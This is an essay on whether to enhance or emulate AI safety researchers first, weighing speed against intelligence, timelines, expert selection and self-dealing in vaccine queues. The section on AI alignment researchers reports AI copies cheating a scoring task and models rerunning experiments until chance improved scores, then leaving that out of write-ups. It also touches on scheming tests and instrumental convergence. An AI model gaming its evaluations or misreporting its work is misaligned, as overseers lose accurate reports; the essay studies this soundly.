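In the comments on the davidad dialogue, Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that faster alignment researchers would not be enough for victory. He added that uploading should also let people upgrade themselves, which he expected to work, although it would not be trivial. Another commenter thought speed might be enough, because a community of ordinary alignment researchers could probably solve alignment in a hundred years if it is solvable at all. Yudkowsky guessed that at the end of the hundred years such a community "picks out a plausible-sounding non-solution and kills everyone".

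Both thought a century of work would produce many ideas, but they disagreed about whether the researchers could tell which ideas were wrong.

Running researchers faster is therefore a different proposal from making them smarter. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed has a thousand times as many hours to find and check ideas, but the same mind does the checking and will tend to overlook the same kinds of mistakes. Enhancement might improve the checking, as Yudkowsky and Soares hope when they describe people who catch their own rationalisations. Someone who agrees with the commenter could support fast emulations, or a hundred-year pause without enhancing anyone. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky would want smarter people, and would value fast emulations mainly as a step towards them.

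The history of cryptography offers evidence for both sides. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption method that looked secure to capable people, and in 1982 Adi Shamir broke its basic version. So ordinary researchers do catch each other's mistakes, but catching this one took four years of attacks on a published system whose failure harmed hardly anyone. Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, a 2025 essay on human intelligence amplification, that AGI would allow no such second attempt. With most problems people can try things and learn from what goes wrong, but when the first failure is fatal they have to get the theory right beforehand.

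Other commenters asked Yudkowsky whether his prediction covered only the present mix of alignment researchers, or also the top tenth for security-minded thinking, a community made up entirely of copies of him, or one whose members he could choose. One person asked whether he was assuming that somebody would definitely build AGI when the time ran out, using whichever solution looked best. The thread has no answer to these questions. The last one matters a good deal, because a community able to admit that it didn't know yet could ask for another hundred years.

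There is some evidence that extra ability helps even very able people. A 2008 study by Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow followed 1,586 people for more than 25 years. All had scored in the top 1% for their age on a mathematics test at 13 or younger. Among those with the same level of degree, people with higher early scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. But these outcomes measure how much people produce, while Yudkowsky worries that researchers will accept ideas that are wrong. No comparable study shows that a jump in intelligence makes people better at noticing that a theory they like is wrong.

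Benson-Tilsen also offers a more general argument, using a test that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to expose status quo bias. Hardly anyone thinks that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk of extinction. The present level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so an increase would probably help. He doesn't present this as a proof. The argument is about people in general, so it gives no reason to start with safety researchers. It also doesn't show how large an increase would be enough.

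The commenter who favoured speed also argued that if upgraded people could solve alignment, and fast researchers could work out how to upgrade people, then fast researchers are enough. Mistakes in upgrading are easier to undo than mistakes in building a superintelligence, because a team that damaged one emulation could go back to a saved copy and try again. But some damage would be hard to recognise. Salamon noted in 2011 that uploads could try to enhance themselves by altering their own brains, but warned that once people start editing, brains "can become inhuman fast". Tests would reveal a lost memory but might miss a small change in what someone cares about, particularly if every tester had changed in the same way.

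### Four thousand years, or twenty

The four thousand years in Salamon's example come from multiplying a four-year lead by a speed-up of a thousand. This assumes that the emulated researchers never have to wait for anything. Suppose instead that some of the work has to happen in real time, because it involves training an AI model, running a physical experiment or getting an answer from a living person. Let *f* be that share of the work, measured by how long each part would take at ordinary speed, and let *s* be the speed-up for everything else. Then

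overall speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a fifth of the work can't be sped up and the rest runs a thousand times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.0008), or just under five. The four-year lead would then equal about 20 years of ordinary research.

| Share of the work in real time | Years of research from a four-year lead, speed-up of 100 | Years of research from a four-year lead, speed-up of 1,000 |
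|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 4,000 |
| 0.1% | 364 | 2,001 |
| 1% | 201 | 364 |
| 5% | 67 | 79 |
| 20% | 19 | 20 |
| 50% | 8 | 8 |

If a fifth of the work has to happen in real time, making the hardware ten times faster adds less than a year of research. The researchers would get the hundred years in Yudkowsky's exchange out of a four-year lead only if they kept real-time work below about 4% of the total.

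Faster researchers could avoid some of the waiting by preparing other experiments, or working on something else, while one ran. So *f* depends on the longest chain of experiments in which each needs the result of the one before. They might also turn to theory, as Salamon expected, since at a speed-up of a thousand, a three-month training run would feel like 250 years.

The value of speed therefore depends on what kind of problem alignment is. If Aschenbrenner is right that it is an experimental science, *f* is large and fast emulations gain a modest advantage. If it is mostly theory, *f* is small and they gain centuries, but with few experiments to correct them. Yudkowsky expects people to settle on a plausible mistake under those conditions. The case for emulating researchers without enhancing them is strongest somewhere in between, where occasional experiments are enough to catch the errors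 in long stretches of theory.

The lead may not last four years either. In *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, Lukas Finnveden does a similar calculation for AI researchers, with hundreds of thousands of models each thinking 10 to 100 times faster than a person. In his simple model, a cautious group keeps its lead only while it leaks no technology and moves as fast as its competitors, and being more careful would gradually use up the lead. At 100 times human speed, six months would give each model 50 years of thought. If a fifth of the work could not be sped up, each model would do less than two and a half years of work in that time.

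Salamon's example also assumed plenty of hardware. One sceptic in the davidad thread estimated in 2023 that a single upload would need 300,000 times the processing power of GPT-4 just to talk as quickly as GPT-4 did. The chips alone would cost about $30 billion. After another commenter queried the number of synapses, the sceptic admitted to a division error that had made the ratio ten times too high, which would lower the price to about $3 billion. Chips have improved since then. Even so, the sceptic's comparison with "putting 10 or even 100 people in an office" is fair, and an early emulation could easily come out worse.

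### AI systems as alignment researchers

If AI systems can do alignment research themselves, there may be no need to enhance or emulate human researchers. The clearest test so far is in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The test used a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for humans, and the strong one for a future AI that is smarter than they are. A good method lets the strong model learn the intended task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

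The researchers measured success as the performance gap recovered, which is the strong model's improvement over its teacher divided by the largest improvement possible. If the teacher scored 60 on a test and the strong model could reach 80 with perfect training, a score of 70 would recover half the gap, giving a value of 0.5.

Two human researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier work, and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a combined 800 hours over five more days. Each could run code, post findings to a shared forum and send its ideas to a server for scoring. The copies recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour for each copy.

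Their best method also worked on tasks they had not seen, though less reliably, recovering 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made the coding results worse. When the team tried the best method on a full-sized commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, they found no statistically significant improvement. They had tried only one idea and scored it in a simple way, so this may be weak evidence about the approach in general. The result still matters because commercial models are the ones that need aligning.

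Some of the copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, and had the strong model give that answer without consulting the teacher. Another was supposed to predict whether pieces of code worked, but ran them instead. The team caught and disqualified these entries. It could do so because the problem was small and had a known right answer, and it acknowledges that most alignment problems are much less well defined.

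When the nine copies all started from the same point, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still did almost three times as well as the humans. Giving each copy a different hint, even a vague one, helped a lot. A thousand emulated copies of one brilliant researcher might have the same trouble, so an emulation project would do better to scan several people who think differently.

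AI systems did worse when they had to invent something without a ready-made list of starting points. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to find a new method for the later stages of training an AI. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% once they accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

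Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method scored higher but still fell short of it. The comparison is harsh, since Owen and Bye chose a human success, and most human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours wouldn't have matched it either. The misleading write-ups are more worrying for safety work, because a person has to check everything.

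Results on shorter tasks are better. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models (*Research acceleration*, 2026, cited in Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). The company still describes humans as central to the work. *Technical primer*, published on 30 November by staff at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise says that people set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

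These results weaken the case for faster researchers much more than the case for smarter ones, because AI can already produce and test ideas quickly for $22 an hour. Anthropic's team says the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them, and warns that future models may produce an "alien science" that humans find hard to check. Yudkowsky and Soares already reject AI-led alignment for this reason. A few enhanced reviewers might then be more useful than many fast researchers, if they were ready in time.

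### How long there is

Current forecasts differ by well over a decade. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects the company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. The median of 2047 mentioned earlier comes from a late 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. The first milestone could arrive years before the second. But small changes in wording moved the survey answers by even more. When the question was about machines fully automating every occupation, the median answer was 2116.

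Opinions also change quickly. A year earlier, the median answer to the same question about every task was 2060, so the forecast moved 13 years closer. The 2023 respondents had not yet seen AI agents carry out research projects.

More data might not settle the matter soon. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports on a workshop where experts disagreed about how far AI could automate its own development. The organisers traced much of the disagreement to the experts' underlying assumptions.

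Strong enhancement is late on almost any of these dates. A commenter on *Significantly enhancing adult intelligence with gene editing* thought it would probably take 10 to 20 years just to prove the concept in mice. A human emulation project could start in about a decade at the earliest, and embryo selection would produce its first researchers in the 2050s. The recipients would then have to do the research, which Yudkowsky thinks would take ordinary people more than 30 to 50 years. If adult gene editing worked in people by 2045 and the enhanced researchers needed only ten years, they would finish in 2055, eight years after the survey's median date for AI that outperforms humans at everything.

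At least one company with money at stake has acted on this reasoning. AE Studio, an American software firm, used profits from its consulting work to develop brain-computer interfaces, which it hoped would increase people's control over their own lives. As its leaders came to expect advanced AI sooner, they shifted to alignment research. That decision doesn't show that their forecast was right, but the firm had good reasons to stay in brain-computer interfaces, where it already had engineers and a reputation.

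Even if timelines are short, a drug or stimulation device that made researchers slightly better next year would arrive in time. But the effects measured so far are too small to change anyone's estimate of whether alignment gets solved, and the techniques that might be strong enough would take longer to develop.

### Could emulation research bring the danger closer?

Salamon worried that the work leading up to emulation would also speed up brain-like AI, a risk that the other techniques mostly avoid. Critics have since built on this worry to argue that emulation research does harm unless it succeeds completely.

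They argue that because some features of the brain are much easier to reproduce than others, scientists will have working models of parts of the brain long before they can copy a person. Such a model might capture some of what makes brains good at learning without any of what makes people kind or trustworthy. AI companies, which have more money and engineers than any emulation project, would quickly build useful parts into their own systems. On this view, a project that is between about 5% and 95% complete makes the world more dangerous, and most projects stop in that range.

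Scientists building an emulation may be tempted to train an artificial network to replace any part of the brain whose workings they can't measure. It is easier to train a network to be useful than to make it work as a human brain does, so each replacement would tend to make the emulation more capable but less like a person. The emulation might behave normally for half a minute but become steadily stranger over a week.

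One possible precaution is to copy the brain's wiring and electrical activity without copying its learning rules, which are probably what an AI company would most want. But that would produce the frozen emulation described earlier, which would be of little use to alignment. The knowledge needed to make an emulated researcher useful is largely the same knowledge that would be dangerous if misused.

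The argument is plausible, but it depends on AI developers needing help from neuroscience, and so far they have needed very little. Progress in today's leading systems has come far more from computing power and data than from discoveries about the brain. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AI, has argued that mapping the brain's connections is good for safety on balance, partly because it could help emulation arrive before other kinds of brain-like AI. In introducing the unanswered questions in the davidad dialogue, Jacobjacob also raises the possibility that short timelines have made the objection moot.

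If language models lead to superintelligence by 2035, unfinished emulation research will probably have neither caused nor prevented it. The research is more dangerous if AI development slows down or stops, because partial brain models could then offer a way around whatever was holding it back. For example, a treaty that limited the size of AI training runs might not cover a learning method copied from the cortex that needed a hundredth of the computing power.

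### If AI development stops first

Proponents answer most of these timing problems by pointing to the halt in AI development that Yudkowsky and Soares want first. According to a tweet that a LessWrong user copied into *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky's three most important projects are, in order, to avert all creation of superintelligence in the near and medium term, to augment adult intelligence, and to build "superbabies". Benson-Tilsen also reads him as proposing enhancement for a world that has already delayed AGI.

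With a halt in place, the fourth premise depends on whether the halt lasts long enough to develop the technique and do the research that follows, rather than on forecasts of AI. That might take 30 years for adult gene editing and 40 or more for selected embryos. Benson-Tilsen calls the delay unstable, and the long history of falling computing costs is good reason to agree, since further declines would let more groups break the rules each year.

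Enhancement might help a halt last. Benson-Tilsen suggests that if many more brilliant people were curing diseases and inventing things, there would be less reason to gamble on AGI for the same benefits. AI developers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings from large numbers of people who were plainly cleverer and better informed. But these effects would require a great many enhanced people, not just a few dozen alignment researchers. Benson-Tilsen also says that his argument about society regulating its own dangerous minorities depends on wide access to enhancement.

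A long halt would also remove much of the urgency of giving researchers the technique first. With 30 years available, doctors could test it slowly on volunteers from all backgrounds, and those who turned out to be good at alignment could then choose to work on it. The urgency would return only if the halt began to fail. Governments would then be under pressure to rush the unfinished technique into use on a chosen group, who would have perhaps a few years to do the work.

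## Are safety researchers the best people to enhance?

A government rushing to use an unfinished technique would probably turn first to current AI safety researchers, because they are easy to find and need the least explanation. Even if the technique works and a few enhanced people could make a difference, it isn't obvious that today's safety researchers are the right people to enhance.

### What the field has going for it

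Safety researchers know things that other capable people mostly don't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, including some safety researchers, and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach the goal. But this idea takes only a minute to explain to an outsider.

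Practical knowledge takes longer to pass on. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that writes a test for scheming (pursuing a hidden aim) and names the file "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see it. They think a human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake. An experienced one would probably also know subtler ways a model can tell it is being tested.

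Motivation may matter more than knowledge. An enhanced mathematician might go back to number theory, and an enhanced programmer might join an AI company and hasten superintelligence. Safety researchers have at least shown what they want to work on. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a survey of about 125 alignment researchers for AE Studio, the firm that moved from brain-computer interfaces to alignment. Roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. But respondents generally rejected the idea that researchers should avoid alignment work that might make AI more capable. After enhancement, someone with those views could speed up AI considerably and consider that acceptable for the sake of progress on alignment.

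Safety researchers are also willing to try enhancement. One participant in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* had bought a brain-stimulation device from Amazon for under $150, despite thinking that they probably don't work. Willingness helps in a first trial, but it is weak evidence of how useful the person will be afterwards, and an enthusiast may be slow to notice that a technique has had no effect.

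### Mathematicians, neuroscientists and negotiators

Yudkowsky has long wanted more people from outside the field. In a passage quoted in the same dialogue, he imagines that in the worlds that survive, half the people going into string theory went into alignment instead. If the field mainly lacks theoretical ability, it would make sense to enhance the best mathematicians and physicists and let them learn alignment.

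*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a 2026 blog post, instead predicts that progress on alignment will take many rounds of experiments on honesty, monitoring and getting models to follow people's intentions, rather than just "one clever idea". If so, someone who has trained and tested large models for years would be a better choice than a string theorist. Many such people work at AI companies and don't call themselves safety researchers.

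Neuroscientists could improve the technique for everyone who received it later. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, one participant feared that an emulation project would get stuck in "endless parameter-fiddling", with researchers adjusting a bad model until it fitted the data so well that nobody noticed it was wrong. Recognising this would take a deep understanding of brains. However, neuroscientists can check a technique without receiving it, and probably should, since people whose brains have changed are badly placed to judge the change.

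A first trial would also need good observers among its subjects. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes the writer Sarah Constantin, who wants groups that experiment with brain stimulation to include artists, meditators, athletes and therapists. They might notice that their peripheral vision had improved, or that they had become less defensive in arguments. Few alignment researchers would qualify for such a group on the basis of their research.

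People skilled in policy might be better candidates for enhancement than technical researchers if the safest strategy is not to build strong AGI yet. In that case, the world mainly lacks people who can get governments to agree to wait and keep to the agreement. But it is harder to tell who is good at policy work, and a person who has become far more persuasive is more worrying than one who has become better at proofs.

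### How long a head start lasts

A project could also enhance the most capable people it could find and teach them alignment afterwards. Suppose it takes five years of study to reach the front of the field. An emulation running at 100 times human speed would get there in about 18 days, and one running at 1,000 times human speed in less than two. A person who learned only 20% faster, thanks to a drug or gene therapy, would still need more than four years.

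To see how much this matters, suppose an insider and an outsider receive the same technique. Let *H* be the number of years, as they experience them, before the work has to be finished. Let *T* be the outsider's training time, and let *k* be how productive the outsider is after training, compared with the insider. The insider does *H* years of work and the outsider does the equivalent of *k*(*H* − *T*), so the outsider achieves more if

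*k* > *H* / (*H* − *T*)

| Situation, with five years of training | Years experienced | Productivity the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Modest enhancement, six years left | 6 | 6 times the insider's |
| Modest enhancement, ten years left | 10 | 2 times |
| Modest enhancement, 30-year halt | 30 | 1.2 times |
| Emulation at 100 times human speed, four-year lead | 400 | 1.013 times |

Hardly any outsider would be worth training if six years were left, but if the person could be run as a fast emulation, an outsider who was 2% better than a safety researcher would be the right choice.

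The last row assumes that none of the training or research has to happen in real time. If a fifth of each does, because it depends on living teachers or real experiments, the training takes about a year and the outsider has to be about 1.35 times as productive. Using many copies of one emulated, experienced researcher as teachers would reduce the wait. An early emulation might also run slowly. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, five years of training would take 600 years.

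Five years may also overstate the insiders' head start. Only about 40% of respondents to Berg and colleagues' survey had been involved in alignment for two years or more. Many have more experience now, but the typical head start at the time was probably short. If ten years remain and an outsider could catch up in two, they would need to be only 1.25 times as productive as an insider to contribute as much.

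An emulation that could not form new memories would reverse the result. Nobody could train it, so its value would depend entirely on what the person knew when scanned. This is the strongest argument for scanning an established alignment researcher, but such an emulation would also be the least able to do original research.

### What counts as progress

Choosing the best safety researchers requires some agreement about who has made progress. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety work, and 53 did so. Respondents rated how far solving each area's problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether spending $10 million on it over two years would bring measurable progress. All but one respondent found at least one area promising on both counts.

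The respondents rated only the areas they knew, so each area received about five ratings. The top-ranked area, predicting which abilities emerge as models grow, had a perfect score for importance, based on ratings from three people. Practical work on testing and monitoring was rated higher than theory. Some of the widest disagreements were about how to implement safety mechanisms and whether theoretical work was tractable.

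Some disagreements would change who looks like a leading researcher. Berg and colleagues found the most enthusiasm for evaluations, which test what models can and will do, and for interpretability, which tries to read a model's internal workings. They suspect that people prefer these areas because progress there is easy to measure and brings prestige, though AE Studio specialises in neglected approaches and has an interest in thinking so. *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, published in 2026 by CaML, a small research group, asked whether deceptive AIs will hide from interpretability tools. Of the forum readers who answered, 84% agreed that they will. A panel of 14 researchers was almost evenly split, and some said it would depend on the details.

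The panel leaned towards people who study animal welfare and extreme suffering, so it doesn't represent the field. But if the forum readers are right, the researcher behind the field's most admired interpretability results may have contributed much less than colleagues believe. A few critics go further. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment can't be solved, in which case even a brilliant alignment researcher is working towards an unreachable goal.

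Researchers agree more about what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out points of broad agreement among dozens of researchers, and its steering committee includes Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. The organisers were looking for agreement, so the document probably leaves out the sharpest disputes. Researchers who agree that a question is important can also still disagree about who has come closest to answering it.

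### Can the field recognise its own experts?

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting bad judgements by professionals, while Gary Klein studied good ones by firefighters and nurses, yet they mostly agreed on when to trust an expert's judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, in which reliable signs point to what will happen, and enough practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those signs.

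Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. The tests later showed whether they were right. By contrast, when Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well, and he remained sure after results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

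Alignment researchers can find out within days whether a method raises a score or a test catches a model that someone has deliberately made deceptive. But they get no such feedback on whether these results would hold for a system much smarter than its overseers. Bowkis and colleagues, who cite Kahneman and Klein, point out that physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance thought to carry light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Like Benson-Tilsen, they doubt that mistakes in alignment could be corrected this way, and they conclude that at any given moment people might be unable to tell whether most alignment research is right or wrong.

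Kahneman and Klein call a mixture of real and imagined skill "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, an alignment researcher could be excellent at designing tests but poor at judging what passing them means for superintelligence. They might feel equally confident about both, since confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

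This evidence is limited because Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and much of alignment research is slow, explicit reasoning that others can check. If someone proved that a design was safe, their reputation wouldn't matter. But a committee would have to choose whom to enhance long before there was such a proof, and it would rely largely on intuition. Kahneman and Klein cite a review in which mathematicians and physicists are among the professions with real expertise, while people who select personnel are among those who perform poorly.

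Asking researchers to rank one another might not help much in choosing whom to enhance. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) describes six workshops for 123 experts in medicine, ecology and related fields. The experts rated how well they and their colleagues would do on factual questions from their own field, and then answered the questions. Their ratings of one another agreed closely, even when they had heard only a one-minute introduction from each person. But none of the workshops showed a statistically significant link between a person's rating from colleagues and their accuracy. The groups had at most 25 members, so a moderate link could have gone undetected. After discussion, a group's average answer was usually at least as good as that of its most highly rated member.

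A selection committee could use this method by asking candidates to predict the results of alignment experiments that others had run but not yet published, and scoring their predictions over a year or two. Outsiders could take the same test after some preparation. The scores would measure how well people understand present systems, which is only part of what the job requires, but they would be better evidence than reputation. The committee would also do better to choose several high scorers than to look for one genius.

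### Who would volunteer

The best candidates might refuse, especially if emulation requires a scan that destroys the brain. A commenter on the davidad dialogue doubted that many people would agree to this, and thought anyone who did was probably "deeply atypical and potentially a dangerous fanatic". The project would also need volunteers who could contribute to the research, which the commenter called an uncomfortably narrow selection.

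Other readers offered astronauts as a counterexample. One imagined "uploadonauts", the best and brightest of a young civilisation, who would train for years before setting out on a dangerous mission for humanity. The sceptic answered that astronauts usually come home, whereas an upload would certainly die physically, might not be revived, and if revived would live with an altered and probably damaged mind in a world with little to see or feel. The reply was that people have gone to war, or on expeditions, with at least a 50% chance of dying, and that while some of them were fanatics, others were sane people who cared about something larger than their own lives.

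The reply is right that accepting a great risk doesn't make someone a fanatic, but its examples are weaker than they look. NASA lost two of its 135 space shuttle flights, so death was far from certain. Another reader mentioned Nanga Parbat, a Himalayan mountain where 31 people died before anyone reached the top. More than half of the dead were Sherpas and Gurkhas working for the expeditions, and most of the climbers who tried survived.

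A researcher's willingness to be scanned depends largely on their beliefs about personal identity. Someone who expects to wake up as the emulation will see the scan as a very risky procedure, while someone who thinks the emulation would be another person will see it as suicide. The first belief is fairly common among rationalists and doesn't make anyone dangerous, but relying on volunteers who hold it would exclude many excellent researchers.

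Astronauts are sane partly because NASA can choose from many applicants. In 2025 it picked ten from more than 8,000, so it could turn away anyone who worried the psychologists. A project to emulate safety researchers would have far fewer people to choose from. If there are 1,000 safety researchers and 2% would accept a destructive scan, the project would have 20 volunteers. If half of them passed the psychological screening and a tenth of those were among the best in the field, only one candidate would remain, and the project would be under great pressure to overlook any doubts about that person.

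Screening would have to cover motives as well as mental health. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in* fears that uploading will allow greater differences in power than ever before, and so hopes to become one of the early emulations and shape their culture, regulations and technology. That motive is sane and even public-spirited, but someone who volunteers to influence the rules may not want to spend a thousand years on alignment.

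People who are already dying have much less to lose, and one commenter on the davidad dialogue said they would probably volunteer if they had only weeks to live. Few alignment researchers are in that position, since most of those in the AE Studio survey were under 30. Many more mathematicians, physicists and engineers are near the end of their lives, and some might volunteer. If the emulations could learn and ran at 100 times human speed, the project could recruit from this larger group and teach them alignment in a few weeks.

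## Checking for self-dealing: experts and officials who put themselves first

The argument for enhancing or emulating alignment researchers first has come mostly from people who work on AI risk or know people who do. Some of these advocates would be candidates. This raises the question of self-dealing, which means using a position of trust or expertise to benefit oneself or one's own group. People who do this often sincerely believe that everyone else will gain too.

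### Why an interested expert can still be right

An argument can be sound even if the person making it would profit from it. A surgeon's fee for removing your appendix doesn't affect whether the appendix is inflamed. But most patients can't check the diagnosis, so they rely partly on the surgeon's judgment, and the fee gives them a reason to trust that judgment less.

An expert's recommendation that safety researchers go first is weaker evidence when the expert hopes for a place. Suppose you initially think there is a 50% chance that they should go first. An expert with nothing to gain would recommend this 90% of the time if it were right and 10% of the time if it were wrong, so the recommendation should raise your estimate to 90%. An expert who hopes for a place might recommend it 90% of the time if it were right and 60% of the time if it were wrong, so the recommendation should raise your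 estimate only to 60%.

The risk of self-dealing matters most for judgements that outsiders have to take on trust, including how much extra intelligence would help with alignment and which researchers are best. It doesn't affect reasoning that readers can check for themselves, such as how real-time experiments would affect a four-year lead.

### Three vaccine queues and an Ebola drug

In December 2020, managers at Stanford's hospitals in California used a formula to rank staff for their first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. Only seven residents, who are qualified doctors still in specialist training, made the list, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). Stanford had about 1,300 residents and fellows, many of whom treated Covid patients every day.

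A manager told protesters that the algorithm "clearly didn't work", but PBS pointed out that it was only a set of instructions that people had written. The algorithm favoured older people. Residents told ProPublica that they had lost out because they were young and had no fixed department to enter into the calculation. A critic quoted in Government Technology complained that a 68-year-old radiologist and executives working from home had been ranked ahead of 29-year-olds in the emergency department.

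The residents exposed the problem themselves. Their letter, quoted by Michigan Public (2020), alleged that someone had found the error on the Tuesday and that leaders chose not to correct it before releasing the plan later that week. About 100 residents and fellows then protested at an event the hospital had planned as a photo opportunity, according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). Stanford's leaders apologised, moved residents up the queue and set up a new committee.

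There is no good evidence that the managers meant to favour senior staff. This makes the case more useful here, because the rule they fixed in advance named no one but still favoured people who resembled them.

When the Chinese state company Sinopharm was testing a vaccine in Peru, it sent 3,200 "courtesy doses" in addition to those for the trial, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The researchers running the trial had asked for the extra doses. Some went secretly to 487 people, months before the public could get any approved vaccine. The recipients included President Martín Vizcarra, business executives and relatives of well-connected people. Scientific American reports that the rectors of both universities involved in the trial also received shots.

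The newspaper Peru 21 revealed Vizcarra's vaccination in February 2021, after Congress had removed him from office for other reasons. He replied that he had volunteered for the trial and that volunteers had to keep quiet about it. The Buenos Aires Times reported that the university leading the trial denied he had been a volunteer. The health minister, Pilar Mazzetti, resigned. She said she had known nothing about Vizcarra's shot, and that decision-makers shouldn't join trials because they might skew the results. Days later, her own name was found on the list, according to Andina's *Peru's President confirms 487 got vaccinated outside trials, including public officials*. IJNet's *How Peru’s Salud con Lupa mapped the “Vacunagate” network* (2021) reports that more than 40 officials resigned.

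Vizcarra defended himself as someone who had taken a risk for science, and early recipients of enhancement could make the same defence. But trial volunteers accept that they may get a placebo, and researchers record what happens to them. People who took the courtesy doses outside the trial got the vaccine without contributing to the evidence about it.

Argentina had a vaccination rule that put doctors, other health workers and the elderly first, but its health minister, Ginés González García, bypassed it. This came to light because the journalist Horacio Verbitsky, one of those who benefited, talked about it on the radio. He said he had called the minister, an old friend, and that a team of vaccinators was at the ministry when he arrived, according to The Gleaner (2021).

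González García lost his job, and a list of about 70 people vaccinated out of turn soon became public. The Buenos Aires Times reported that it included the 38-year-old economy minister and a former president, Eduardo Duhalde, with his wife and daughters. President Alberto Fernández called the vaccinations reprehensible but denied that they were a crime, according to the newspaper's *Fernández fights back as 'VIP vaccine' scandal grows*. Duhalde, at 79, was old enough for a priority group anyway. It is also reasonable to argue that ministers should be protected so that the government can keep working, but that argument wouldn't cover Duhalde's daughters.

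The use of ZMapp in 2014 is harder to judge. This mixture of antibodies against Ebola had been tested only in animals, and very little of it existed. In July, Sheik Umar Khan, who was leading Sierra Leone's response and was the country's only virologist, caught Ebola. According to the New York Times, as quoted by Mount Sinai, a team from Doctors Without Borders and the World Health Organization debated through the night whether to give him the drug and decided against it.

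Their medical reasons were that Khan's body had started making antibodies and that he was due to move to a better-equipped European hospital (The Christian Science Monitor, *Doctors defend decision to not give experimental Ebola drug*). They also worried about favouring one man over hundreds of other patients, and about a public backlash if people thought the drug had killed a national hero (Reuters, 2014). They never told Khan that the drug existed, and he died on 29 July.

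Days later, news broke that two infected American aid workers in Liberia, Kent Brantly and Nancy Writebol, had received ZMapp. Both survived. No published rule explained the choice, though HospiMedica suggested the American "compassionate use" procedure might have applied. Medical Xpress reported in August that the supply had run out after three patients. By then, according to National Geographic (2014), people were asking why the drug had gone to Americans and not Africans.

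Kevin Donovan, a bioethicist at Georgetown University, defended the choice in Medical Xpress (2014). He thought the Americans' medical training would have helped them understand the risks, and that they were especially deserving because they had deliberately put themselves in danger. Both reasons applied at least as strongly to Khan.

At the time, nobody knew whether ZMapp would have helped or harmed Khan. In a 2016 trial, 22% of patients on ZMapp died, compared with 37% on standard care alone, but the trial was too small to show whether the drug worked. His case shows how guarding against favouritism can go too far. The doctors withheld the drug partly because they feared seeming to favour an important person, even though his survival would have helped many others, and they gave him no say in the decision.

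### Why health workers could go first

Stanford's residents also asked for an earlier place in the queue, and hardly anyone called them selfish. The usual justification for giving someone a scarce good first is instrumental value, meaning that others will benefit from what that person then does.

Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues set out the standard version in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (2020). They wanted tests, protective equipment, vaccines and ventilators to go first to front-line health workers and people who keep critical infrastructure running, particularly those who are at high risk of infection and hard to replace. They stressed that these workers aren't worth more than other people, and warned against using the rule to help the rich, the famous or the politically powerful. They also proposed some priority for participants in vaccine and treatment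 research.

An obvious objection is that doctors helped to write a rule that put their own profession first. Emanuel is a doctor, as are several of his co-authors, and so were most members of the committee that put American health workers at the front of the vaccine queue in December 2020.

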